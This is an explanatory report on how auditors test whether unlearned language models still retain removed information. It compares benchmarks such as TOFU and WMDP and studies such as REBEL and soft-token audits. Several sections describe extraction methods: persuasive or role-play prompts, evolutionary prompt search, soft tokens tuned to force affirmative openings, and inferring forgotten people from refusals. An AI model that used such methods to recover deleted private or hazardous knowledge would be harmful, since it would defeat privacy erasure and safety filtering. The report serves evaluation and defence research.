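# Strong and weak auditors in tests of whether an unlearned model still retains information

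## What an unlearning audit asks, and how auditors differ

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds certain information. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace the demand for it partly to privacy law, such as Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request the erasure of their personal data. Developers also hope to remove knowledge that would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In either case, an auditor has to test whether the information is really gone.

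For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, including Taylor Zimmerman, whose postcode is N5J2E7. They trained a language model until it reproduced the postcode exactly, then applied several unlearning methods and asked for it again. One of the resulting models produced a long run of eights, another a sentence about not being familiar with the topic, and a third a well-formed but incorrect postcode. A model that still retains N5J2E7 but has stopped printing it could give any of these replies, so none of them is proof that the unlearning succeeded.

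*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a precise definition of removal. Suppose that Zimmerman's postcode had been different, and that the developers had trained and unlearned the model in the same way. If unlearning removes the information, the final model should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the model's weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition suits facts that nobody could guess, such as a postcode, since three letters alternating with three digits allow about 17.6 million combinations. Measuring $I$ directly would mean training many models on many different answers,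 so auditors look for indirect evidence, and what they find depends on what they can examine.

### From a question to an answer

A language model computes with numbers, so it must convert a question about Zimmerman's address into numbers before it can answer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) assigned to that token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them. The intermediate vectors are called activations. The transformations depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use.

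After the last layer comes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: if token $v$ has the logit $z_v$, its probability of coming next is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

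Someone who reads only the reply sees one token from each round, but not how the model scored the others. If unlearning dropped the correct first letter of the postcode from first place to second, the reply could change completely while the logits barely changed. An auditor who has the model on their own computer can read the logits, inspect the activations or edit the weights. They can also insert a soft token, a vector among the input embeddings that need not match any word in the vocabulary. They tune this vector by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges its numbers in the direction that most improves a chosen score.

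### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning problems divide the training data into a forget set, which holds the data to be removed, and a retain set, which holds the data whose effect should stay. The original model is trained on both sets, while a retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Exact unlearning yields a model whose outputs follow the same probability distribution as the retrained model's. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write this as $p(f_u(x) = y) = p(f_{ret}(x) = y)$ for every training example $(x, y)$, where $f_u$ is the unlearned model and $f_{ret}$ the retrained one. Retraining meets this condition by definition, but few can afford to retrain a large model. Splitting the data among several models reduces the work, because a deletion request then requires retraining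 only the models that used the record. Even so, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, judge exact unlearning largely impractical at scale.

Approximate unlearning requires only that the model be close to the retrained one. Some approximate methods, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues call certified, come with a mathematical proof of how close it is. Heuristic methods, which include the six that matter most in audits of language models, have no such proof.

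Gradient ascent changes a model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. The procedure does nothing to protect the model's other abilities and can ruin them.

Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the forget set $S_F$ while continuing to train it normally on the retain set $S_R$, which contains what it should keep. It does this by minimising $-L(S_F) + L(S_R)$, where $L$ is the loss.

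Another way to protect the retain set is to add a KL penalty to gradient ascent. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It grows as the updated model's next-token probabilities on the retain set move away from the original model's, and it does not apply to the forget set.

In refusal training, developers pair each question in the forget set with an answer such as "I don't know" and train the model on these pairs together with the retain set. The training objective does not directly penalise the old answer. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used 100 versions of the refusal and called the method preference optimisation, while other researchers call it IDK.

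Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. Its loss for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the answer's probability under the model being updated, $\pi_{ref}$ is its probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating the expression gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{ref}^\beta)$. This factor equals one at the start, when the two probabilities are equal, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the updates fade where plain gradient ascent would continue.

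Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers the activations of a few chosen layers towards a random vector when the model processes text from the forget set. It keeps those activations close to their original values on other text.

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what they are intended to do. Gradient ascent and related methods such as NPO are intended to remove information. Refusal training and RMU are intended to suppress it, so the model may still encode the information as long as it behaves as if it did not. They suggest that a data-protection request may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. However, a method intended to remove information may only suppress it. Hu and colleagues exclude techniques that change only the prompt or the decoding rule, not the weights, because anyone who has the model can undo those changes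 and recover the original.

### The benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by the language model GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on the 4,000 pairs, meaning they continue its training on them, and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can have learned about them only from the fine-tuning, and producing the retrained model takes only a second round of fine-tuning without the forgotten authors. Chen and colleagues point out that models newer than the benchmark may already have been trained on it, so they could have learned about the authors before the fine-tuning.

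TOFU's main score is forget quality, which rests on a quantity called the truth ratio. For a question $q$, take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same style. Then

$$R_{truth} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. The ratio is small if the model favours the truth. Maini and colleagues compute it for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model, and compare the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. The p-value is the forget quality.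 When they compared an original model with a retrained one on the largest forget set, it was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, so the test separates the two without difficulty. A value near one means that the test found no difference. That is weaker than showing that there is none, and the smallest forget set offers only 40 questions with which to find one.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also depends heavily on which wording of the correct answer is used in the calculation. That study reports the base-10 logarithm of the p-value as "forget quality", so published figures are not always on the same scale. Hu and colleagues instead use the term for the average error of the model's answers, which ranges from 0 when every answer is right to 1 when every answer is as wrong as the measure allows.

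Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made Who Is Harry Potter? in 2023 by fine-tuning the open model Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. They estimated what a model without that knowledge would write and trained Llama 2 on that estimate. No complete set of test questions came with the model, so auditors make their own. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 generate 55 questions with short answers, while Chen and colleagues used passages from the model's web page and 20 other trivia items. Results on "Harry Potter" from different groups are therefore hard to compare.

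The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes it as having 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, plus collections of text to forget and to retain for both biology and cybersecurity. A model without the knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. Deeb and Roger had to filter the questions for their audit because some drew on the same information and others tested skills rather than facts.

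### Access, prior knowledge and budget

A weak auditor can only send text prompts and read the replies. A strong auditor has access to the model's embeddings, gradients, activations or weights. An auditor who reads logits is in between, since logits are outputs but carry far more information than the printed text. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) treats greater access as giving greater assurance, with checks on behaviour giving the least, and argues that a trustworthy audit must read the model's representations because activations can hold information that outputs don't show. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports this in unlearned models that no longer print the sensitive text but still carry it in their activations. *Suppression is not Deletion*, which concerns models that write program code, applies this scale of access in a suite of six tests,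 from direct prompting to a separate examination of each layer.

An auditor's strength depends on what it knows beforehand, which can matter as much as its access to the model. The least demanding assumption is that the auditor has only the question. Hu and colleagues also supply the answer with the fact blanked out ("Taylor Zimmerman's address postcode is"), the format of a postcode and the unlearning method. Chen and colleagues supply the whole answer, so the auditor cannot discover anything and the test measures how hard it is to make the model produce the known text. An auditor may also have a second model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that standard evaluations give the person who asked for deletion no verifiable evidence of it. The study proposes a statistic that an auditor computes from the original and unlearned models together, and tests how well it separates forget-set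 examples from retain-set examples.

An auditor's budget covers the number of attempts, the number of optimisation steps and any data for further training. Schwinn and colleagues count a question as leaked if any reply contains the right answer, because a model should not reveal sensitive information however often someone asks. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also tests with repeated sampling, because a model whose most probable answer leaks nothing may still leak in other answers. This reasoning holds for postcodes, where twenty blind guesses have almost no chance of success, but not for facts with few possible values. The data of Hu and colleagues has eight blood types, so twenty independent blind guesses would include the right one 93% of the time.

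The three dimensions vary independently. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives its auditor the least access of all, only text, but a large budget. A second language model writes the prompts and rewrites those that fail. The table places the main audits on each dimension.

| Auditor | Access | Prior knowledge | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Text prompts and replies | The question; the model that grades the replies also has the correct answer | Eight styles of prompt for each of 40 questions, with retries |
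| Schwinn and colleagues | Embeddings; in one variant also activations | The question, without the answer | 1, 5 or 20 tuned vectors; all attempts count together |
| Chen and colleagues | Embeddings | The question and the full answer; the original model for comparison | Up to 16 soft tokens, up to 3,000 steps for each try |
| Hu and colleagues | Logits, though the set-up would permit full access | The question, the answer with the fact blanked out, the fact's format, the unlearning method | One decoding pass per question; for NPO also a search over many candidates |
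| *Suppression is not Deletion* | From prompts to the activations of each layer | Which library features are deprecated and which are current | Training of simple classifiers on the activations |
| Deeb and Roger | Weights | 628 other facts that the model should have lost | Further training on those facts, at several learning rates |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues | Outputs of the unlearned model | The starting weights, the order of the data, the training and unlearning algorithms | Many repetitions of training and unlearning |

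A single label can't capture how auditors differ. Schwinn and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tune the same kind of embedding vector at the same place in the model, but only Chen and colleagues tune it towards the answer itself. Sarmasarkar and colleagues don't look inside the unlearned model, but they can rerun its entire training, which few outsiders could do.

### Misses, false positives and the retrained model

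An audit can miss information that the model still holds, or it can produce a false positive by reporting information that the model doesn't hold. A weak auditor risks misses because they may never find a prompt that draws the information out. False positives become a risk as the auditor gains power. An auditor who tunes soft tokens until the model outputs a known sentence may have supplied that sentence through the tokens. Chen and colleagues set out to measure this risk.

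To recognise either error, an auditor needs to know what score a model would get without the information. The retrained model provides this baseline, which is seldom zero. Llama 2 scored 0.36 for word overlap with the correct answers before it was fine-tuned on TOFU, when it could not have known about the invented authors, and 0.98 afterwards. It probably scored as high as 0.36 because the answers repeat much of the question. An auditor who got 0.36 from an unlearned model and called it leakage would be reporting a false positive.

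The same comparison with a retrained model can reveal retained information when an unlearned model's error is too high. Blind guessing among eight blood types is wrong seven times in eight, so a retrained model should have an error near 0.875. Suppose an unlearned model names a wrong blood type every time, over hundreds of people, for an error of 1.0. It could not avoid the right answer so reliably without information about which answer is right. An auditor who only checks that the error is high would pass this model, while one who compares it with the retrained model would see that some information remains.

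The comparison is fair only if the auditor tests the unlearned and retrained models with the same access, hints and number of attempts. It also has to allow for chance in training, since two retrained models that differ only in their random seed can assign different probabilities to the same answer. This is why Maini and colleagues compare whole distributions of truth ratios rather than single values. The original model is a useful second control, because an audit that finds little of the information even there is too weak to show that an unlearned model has lost it.

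A retrained model is usually out of reach for knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. For example, nobody is likely to repeat the pretraining of Llama 2 without Harry Potter to check one audit. Deeb and Roger instead test facts that are practically impossible to infer from one another, so they can use the accuracy of random guessing as the baseline. Their results also suggest that tests on facts learned in a separate round of fine-tuning may overstate how well unlearning holds up on facts from pretraining. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which use fine-tuned facts because the retrained model then takes little compute to produce, may make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

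## Auditors limited to prompts: adaptive questioning of models that pass the standard test

A benchmark such as TOFU uses a fixed set of questions. Someone talking to a deployed model can read the reply, reword the question and try again. An adaptive audit does this systematically. It needs only text access, but it may reveal information that the fixed questions miss.

Gupta and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, ran such an audit in August 2026 on models that score well on TOFU. They summarised it in a November post on the Microsoft Research blog, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

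### Forty questions in eight styles

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all of TOFU, then applied six unlearning methods. Two leave the weights unchanged and instead add either tuned soft tokens or worked examples with a wrong answer to the input. The other four change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model) and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

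Forget quality, measured by TOFU's p-value, was between 0.919 and 0.999 for NPO, SimNPO and AltPO on all three sizes of forget set, and between 0.466 and 0.765 for RMU. It fell to 0.001 and 0.006 for the two input-based methods on the largest forget set, so the researchers left them out of the adaptive audit.

That audit used the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and Nikolai Abilov. A second language model, which had not seen TOFU, wrote prompts in eight styles. Some gave the unlearned model a role or claimed special authority, while others reworded the question or presented a text to complete. If a prompt failed, the second model revised it and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, judged each reply against the correct answer and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

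| Unlearning method | Forget quality (TOFU's p-value) | Replies counted as leaks | Range across the eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% to 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% to 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% to 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% to 95.0% |
| None (original model) | – | 87.5% | – |

Each method's percentage is based on 320 replies. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO are within eight replies of each other, which is too small a difference to rank them. All four methods' percentages are close to the original model's.

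One of the eight styles adds little to the plain question beyond a request for a factual answer, yet it produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of replies. Perhaps a prompt needs hardly any persuasive wording to make these models leak. But the judge never scored replies to the plain English questions, so the study can't show how much the adaptive prompting contributed.

### What the judge counted as a leak

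One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. The disagreements show that the judge can give a high score to a wrong answer worded like the correct one. Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, but the SimNPO model called them an architect and a journalist. The judge gave this reply 0.739, far above the threshold. The reply repeats eleven of the fourteen words in the correct answer, in the same order.

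Calibrating the threshold, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, would not be enough on these ten replies. A threshold high enough to exclude the wrong occupations would also exclude four of the five replies that the human reader called clear leaks. One of those four reproduced the training answer word for word but scored only 0.412.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. This is weaker support for the judge than it seems, because the two measures can agree by both giving high scores to a well-phrased wrong answer. TOFU's answers repeat much of the question, so a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one and score well on ROUGE-L.

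In this sample of ten replies, two of the seven that the judge called leaks contained no leaked fact. The researchers picked the replies to cover a range of cases, so the sample doesn't give an estimate of the judge's overall error rate, but it does show that some unknown part of the 72.8% to 84.3% consists of wrong answers.

### The missing retrained model

No retrained model was tested on the same prompts, although one must have existed, since forget quality is measured by comparing the unlearned model with it. It would probably have scored well above zero. The paper's main example of a leak is the SimNPO model's statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. Another clear leak in the sample of ten is that he is male.

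With enough attempts, a retrained model can produce information it was never trained on. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked several models which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and took the most revealing of 64 replies from each. The unlearned models produced the correct number, 669, but so did the retrained model, which had never been trained on the relevant news article. A new route number close to the old one is a natural guess, and 64 attempts give a model many chances to make it.

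The same caution applies to fixed pass marks in general. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) set absolute limits on how much unlearning could damage retained facts and how the model could behave after relearning the forgotten ones. A retrained reference model met all the requirements in only 1 of 45 cases. Those limits don't measure leaked replies, but a threshold of 0.2 is equally hard to interpret until someone has tested it on a model that never had the information.

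The leakage scores of different methods barely correlate, with coefficients between −0.022 and 0.290. This is weak evidence that guessing does not explain most of the result. An answer that is easy to guess should be easy for all four models, so the same questions should reveal leakage in each. However, random errors by the judge would also weaken the correlation.

The individual replies are better evidence, because some match the training data so closely that no control is needed to rule out luck. When asked how the professions of Abilov's parents influenced his writing, the NPO model reproduced the 27-word training answer word for word, including the father's artistic skills and the mother's expertise in sociology. The prompt contained the question and some framing, but nothing from the answer. The AltPO model likewise reproduced the sentence about Al-Kuwaiti's literary prize.

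The study therefore shows that models with a forget quality of 0.919 can still hold some answers word for word, but it doesn't show how many. NPO would have undone most of the difference that training on the forget set made if a retrained model had scored 70% under the same prompts, but only a small part if it had scored 10%.

### Prompts written with the answer in view

A hint in the prompt can also produce a false positive. In the ten published examples, Gupta and colleagues add no facts to the question that come from the answer. The risk is greater in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), from which they took their procedure.

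REBEL uses an evolutionary search to find prompts that make an unlearned model leak an answer. A language model writes 1,500 variants of a question, and a judge scores the replies. The next round builds on the twenty best variants, and the search stops when it finds a leak or after five rounds. It can try up to 4,220 prompts per question. On the largest TOFU forget set, plain questions drew the answer from the unlearned models at most 4.75% of the time. Evolved prompts succeeded on 8.25% to 60% of questions, depending on the unlearning method.

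Part of this gain could come from the number of attempts, since the comparison with repeated sampling stopped at 1,000 samples. That explanation fits poorly for a model trained to refuse with a preference-based objective. Its leak rate was zero on plain questions, 4.5% after 500 samples and 4.75% after 1,000, compared with 22% with REBEL. At that rate of increase, three thousand more samples would have added little.

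The greater difficulty is that the model writing the prompts has access to the correct answer. Its instructions forbid including any part of the answer, but it did not always follow them. In one published case, the answer is that an author grew up in Karachi, and the evolved prompts mention Karachi. The unlearned model had already named the city in reply to the plain question, but the judge wrongly scored that reply at 0.20. The later reply, which scored 0.95, was to a prompt that named the city. Hints can also be subtler, as when a question about an author's genre became one about the fictional universe of his books, and the answer was Star Wars.

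Multiple-choice questions are even more exposed, because identifying the right one of four options takes only two bits of information. For 100 biology questions from WMDP, the prompt writer was given the correct option and the wrong option that the model currently ranked highest, and was told, among other things, to add keywords that fit the correct one. In one published example, the rewritten question asks about a different property from the original, so the model may have picked the "correct" option because the question had changed. Success rates rose from 21–32% on plain questions to 31–93% on rewritten ones. Rybak and colleagues didn't run the same search on a retrained model, so the 93% can't be read as the share of knowledge that survived. This version of the audit also uses the probabilities of the four options, which gives it more access than a weak auditor has.

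Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tried to measure how much knowledge a prompt can add. They trained a small model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to tune a string of text on seven of the questions. Placing the string before the questions raised the accuracy of a copy without the extra training from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string injected knowledge. But the copy already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the string may have partly helped it use what it knew.

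They recommend that an audit inject as little information as possible. Hiding the answer from the prompt writer is a start, but thousands of scored attempts also reveal something about the answer. Giving a retrained model the same prompts, and running the same search against it, would show how much the injected information helps.

The two studies also differ on which methods are weak. RMU was the easiest of four methods for Gupta and colleagues to defeat, at 84.3%, but the second hardest of seven for Rybak and colleagues, at 16.5%. The studies used models and forget sets of different sizes, and REBEL's judge had instructions to reject uncertain cases, so neither result is a general ranking of unlearning methods.

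### Fixed prompts on three benchmarks

Using the same few techniques for every question avoids the problem of a prompt writer who knows the answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, using TOFU, the Harry Potter model and RWKU, a benchmark of questions about famous people. They compared five audits they call prompt-based. Three need only text: an instruction to play an obedient assistant, a set of example questions and answers on the same subject, and the masking of key words, which they combined with the examples. The other two use gradients to tune a suffix, so they belong to a strong auditor in this report's terms.

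The audits' effect varied greatly between benchmarks. For the Harry Potter model, the role-play instruction raised word overlap with the correct answers from 0.568 to 0.779, compared with 0.973 before unlearning. On TOFU the audits had little effect. A model that had unlearned ten authors with NPO scored 0.264 on plain questions and between 0.244 and 0.304 under the five audits and their combinations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that TOFU is easier for unlearning methods because they can train on the questions that target the forgotten facts. Someone asking a company to delete their data can't supply every question that might reveal it.

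Refusal training proved fragile on RWKU. A Llama 3 model trained to refuse questions about 30 people scored 0.456 on plain questions and 0.805 with the role-play instruction, slightly more than the original model's 0.794. But the measure, which is based on word overlap, is unreliable here. All twelve unlearned versions of another model, Phi-3, scored higher than the original on plain questions about the forgotten people, with 0.695 to 0.774 against 0.629. Unlearning probably changed the length or style of their replies in a way that raised word overlap, and is unlikely to have taught them new facts about these people.

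Some audits also scored lower than the plain questions. For a model that had unlearned two TOFU authors by gradient ascent, the plain questions scored 0.503, the examples 0.555 and the role-play instruction 0.346. An auditor who used only the role-play would have underestimated how much the model still retained.

The study's clearest evidence that unlearning had blocked only some ways of retrieving a fact comes from an ordinary question. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts was, the Harry Potter model replied that there was no such character, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it replied that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts. The second question doesn't contain the answer, and it uses no pressure or deception.

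### Finding out what a model was made to forget

All of these auditors know which questions to ask. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, September 2026) considers one who does not. This auditor sees only text, has a list of questions from the retain set, and tries to discover the forgotten questions, not their answers.

The method relies on refusals. It extracts names and question templates from the retained questions, combines them, and records which combinations the model refuses to answer. TOFU yields 804,138 combinations, too many to test them all, so the method keeps a running estimate for each name as a beta distribution whose parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both start at 1. A refusal raises $\alpha$ and an ordinary answer raises $\beta$, so the average, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, rises as refusals accumulate. Templates have similar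 estimates, which fall if a template provokes refusals for every name. At each step, the program draws a random value from every distribution and tests the name and template with the highest draws. Most queries therefore test suspicious names, but the program still checks names it has rarely tested.

Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on three benchmarks. When the model had forgotten facts about a single target (such as a person or a pair of linked names), the method identified the target in every run, using at most 5,000 queries. It then recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, judged by topic, but 32% to 42% of the questions it reported were false positives. When the model had forgotten two people, the method always ranked both above everyone else but sometimes got the number of forgotten people wrong. It works only if the forgotten names appear somewhere in the retained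 data and the model refuses in a recognisable way.

Success here does not mean that the model still holds the answers. On one benchmark, the method recovered 96% of the questions even though NPO had reduced word overlap with the forgotten answers to zero. By Deeb and Roger's definition, a model has completely lost Taylor Zimmerman's postcode if it refuses to give it and would have refused in the same way whatever the postcode was. But an outsider can infer from the refusal that someone had the postcode deleted. If a hospital's assistant refuses to discuss one patient in connection with HIV treatment, the refusal could be as damaging as the answer. Exact unlearning would prevent this, because nothing in a retrained model's training would lead it to treat that patient differently from others about whom it has equally little information.

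### What success and failure can show

A successful prompt is stronger evidence of retention when a model without the information would be less likely to give the same answer. With 17.6 million possible postcodes, 4,220 different blind guesses would have about a 0.024% chance of including the right one. A model that produces the postcode from a prompt with no hint therefore almost certainly retains it. A correct birthplace is very weak evidence if the person's name suggests it.

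An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how good the audit is at finding information that is there. Suppose an audit would find a retained answer one time in three and would never report one falsely. An auditor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model retained the answer should still put the chance at 40% after the audit finds nothing. In practice, auditors don't know the detection rate. They can estimate it by trying the prompts on the original model, but the estimate will be too high, because unlearning trains the model not to answer questions of this kind.

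In a second test, Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and used no adaptive prompting. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks, and none of those were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. They report no score for the original model, so we can't tell whether the unlearned models had lost the information or the test was too weak to find it. The test scored replies by word overlap with reference answers. If the models replied in Arabic script and the reference answers were in English, even a correct reply would have scored close to zero.

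Audits with more access also suggest that prompts miss much of the information that models retain. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 publicly available unlearned models and found that most, including models that pass the usual output tests, keep much more internal access to the forgotten knowledge than a retrained model has.

An audit that extracts nothing can still put an upper limit on how often similar questions would work. If an auditor asks 40 questions chosen at random and the model reveals the information in none of its answers, the same procedure would probably succeed on fewer than about 7% of similar questions, with 95% confidence. That figure would not apply to an auditor who worded the questions differently.

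## Auditors who tune the input embeddings without knowing the answer

Soft tokens let an auditor give a model inputs that cannot be written as text. Schwinn and colleagues introduced them as an audit of unlearned models in 2024 and tuned them without using the answers.

### Tuning for the start of a reply

When the researchers asked the Harry Potter model for the name of Harry's godfather, it described a boy from a wealthy family in *The Cuckoo's Calling*. J. K. Rowling wrote that novel under a pen name, so even the wrong reply may reflect something the model retained. The researchers then added soft tokens after the question and tuned them to make the model begin with an affirmative phrase like "Yes, Harry's godfather is". The model continued with "Sirius Black".

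GPT-4 wrote an opening for each of the 55 questions, and the researchers checked by hand that none revealed the answer. For TOFU, the opening was always "Sure, the answer is".

Let $e_i$ be the embeddings of question $i$, $y_i$ the opening and $v$ the soft tokens. The loss $L$ is high when the model $F$ considers the opening improbable. Each step changes the soft tokens by

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_v L(F(e_i \,\|\, v), y_i)\right)$$

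where $\|$ joins the two sequences of vectors. Every number in $v$ moves up or down by $\alpha = 0.001$, whichever makes the opening more probable. The soft tokens start as the embeddings of exclamation marks and go through 100 steps, while the model's weights stay fixed. The model then writes 100 tokens that follow on from the question, the soft tokens and the opening.

In the individual version of the audit, each question gets its own soft tokens. In the universal version, all questions share one set, which minimises the average loss:

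$$\min_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(F(e_i \,\|\, v), y_i)$$

Leaving the answer out of the tuning matters because a tuned input can carry a lot of information. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 ordinary tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits. About 1,430 bits would be enough to specify the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions. Soft tokens can carry even more, and Chen, Xu and colleagues found that tuning them towards a known answer produces that answer whether or not the model learned it. In the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, the loss depends only on the opening, so nothing in the tuning favours "Sirius Black" over any other name.

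The auditor does use the answer to score the replies. It collects replies at several points during the tuning and counts a question as a success if any of them contains the right keyword. Choosing one reply out of 20 adds at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the answer to each question. That is enough to pick the right option from a short list of guesses, but not to supply an unusual name such as Aragog, Hagrid's giant spider.

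### The Harry Potter test

The table shows the results for the 55 questions, each of which accounts for 1.8 percentage points. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and audit | Attempts per question | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% | 19 |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% | 2 |
| Unlearned model, two logit-lens methods | – | 7.2% and 9.0% | 4 and 5 |
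| Unlearned model, individual soft tokens | 20 or 100 | 20% to 25.5% | 11 to 14 |
| Unlearned model, universal soft tokens | 20 or 100 | 25.5% to 30.9% | 14 to 17 |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | 100 | 27.8% | 15 |
| Unlearned model, sampling and soft tokens | Not stated | 38.2% | 21 |

The logit-lens methods involve no tuning. They apply the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which words come out as most probable. For repeated sampling, the auditor draws each token at random from the ten most probable, at a temperature of 2, which makes less probable tokens more likely than usual. The score of 27.8% is impossible with 55 questions but matches 15 out of 54, so one question may be missing. The number of attempts with soft tokens is unclear, because the main text gives 20 and an appendix gives 100.

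The auditor got the best score, 30.9%, by decoding text from the activations of every layer and accepting a correct answer from any of them. The February 2024 preprint by Schwinn and colleagues also gives separate results for the last layer, which produces the model's ordinary reply. On that layer, universal soft tokens scored 16.4% to 25.5% and individual ones scored 14.5% to 20%.

Scoring by keyword is lenient. In one published example, a reply counts as correct even though the model first gives the three-headed dog's name as an emoji and assigns other emojis to the dogs in the second and third books before writing "Fluffy". Someone who didn't know the answer could not tell which of many such replies to believe, and Schwinn and colleagues did not test whether the affirmative opening makes the model invent more. This matters less for an audit than for someone trying to learn the fact, because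 a model that produces the right name more often than chance must retain something.

### Why fewer soft tokens did better

Twenty soft tokens drew out less information than one. With individual soft tokens, the model answered 14 questions when there was one token per question, 12 when there were five and 11 when there were twenty. With the universal version, it answered 17, 17 and 14.

Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The vectors are tuned to make the model produce an opening such as "Yes, Harry's godfather is", but the auditor wants the words that come next. With twenty freely adjustable vectors, the tuning can find an input that forces out the opening but disrupts the rest of the model's computation. A single vector offers fewer ways to do this. Sharing the vectors between questions also limits overfitting, because an input that exploits a quirk of one question is unlikely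 to work for the others.

The researchers also measured how far the tuning had moved the vectors. Larger movements went with less fluent text and fewer correct answers, as the explanation predicts. However, the results for one and twenty vectors differ by only three questions in each version, and the pattern did not appear on TOFU, where the number of vectors made hardly any difference. An auditor who wants to avoid misses should therefore try several numbers of vectors, because the most powerful optimisation may not give the most sensitive audit.

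### Questions left out of the tuning

If an auditor tunes and tests on the same questions, a correct answer might come partly from the tuning, for example if an opening contained a hint that the manual check missed. Testing on held-out questions, which aren't used in the tuning, removes most of this risk. Soft tokens tuned on a question about Harry's godfather can't have picked up the name of Hagrid's spider, so that name must come from the model or from a lucky guess.

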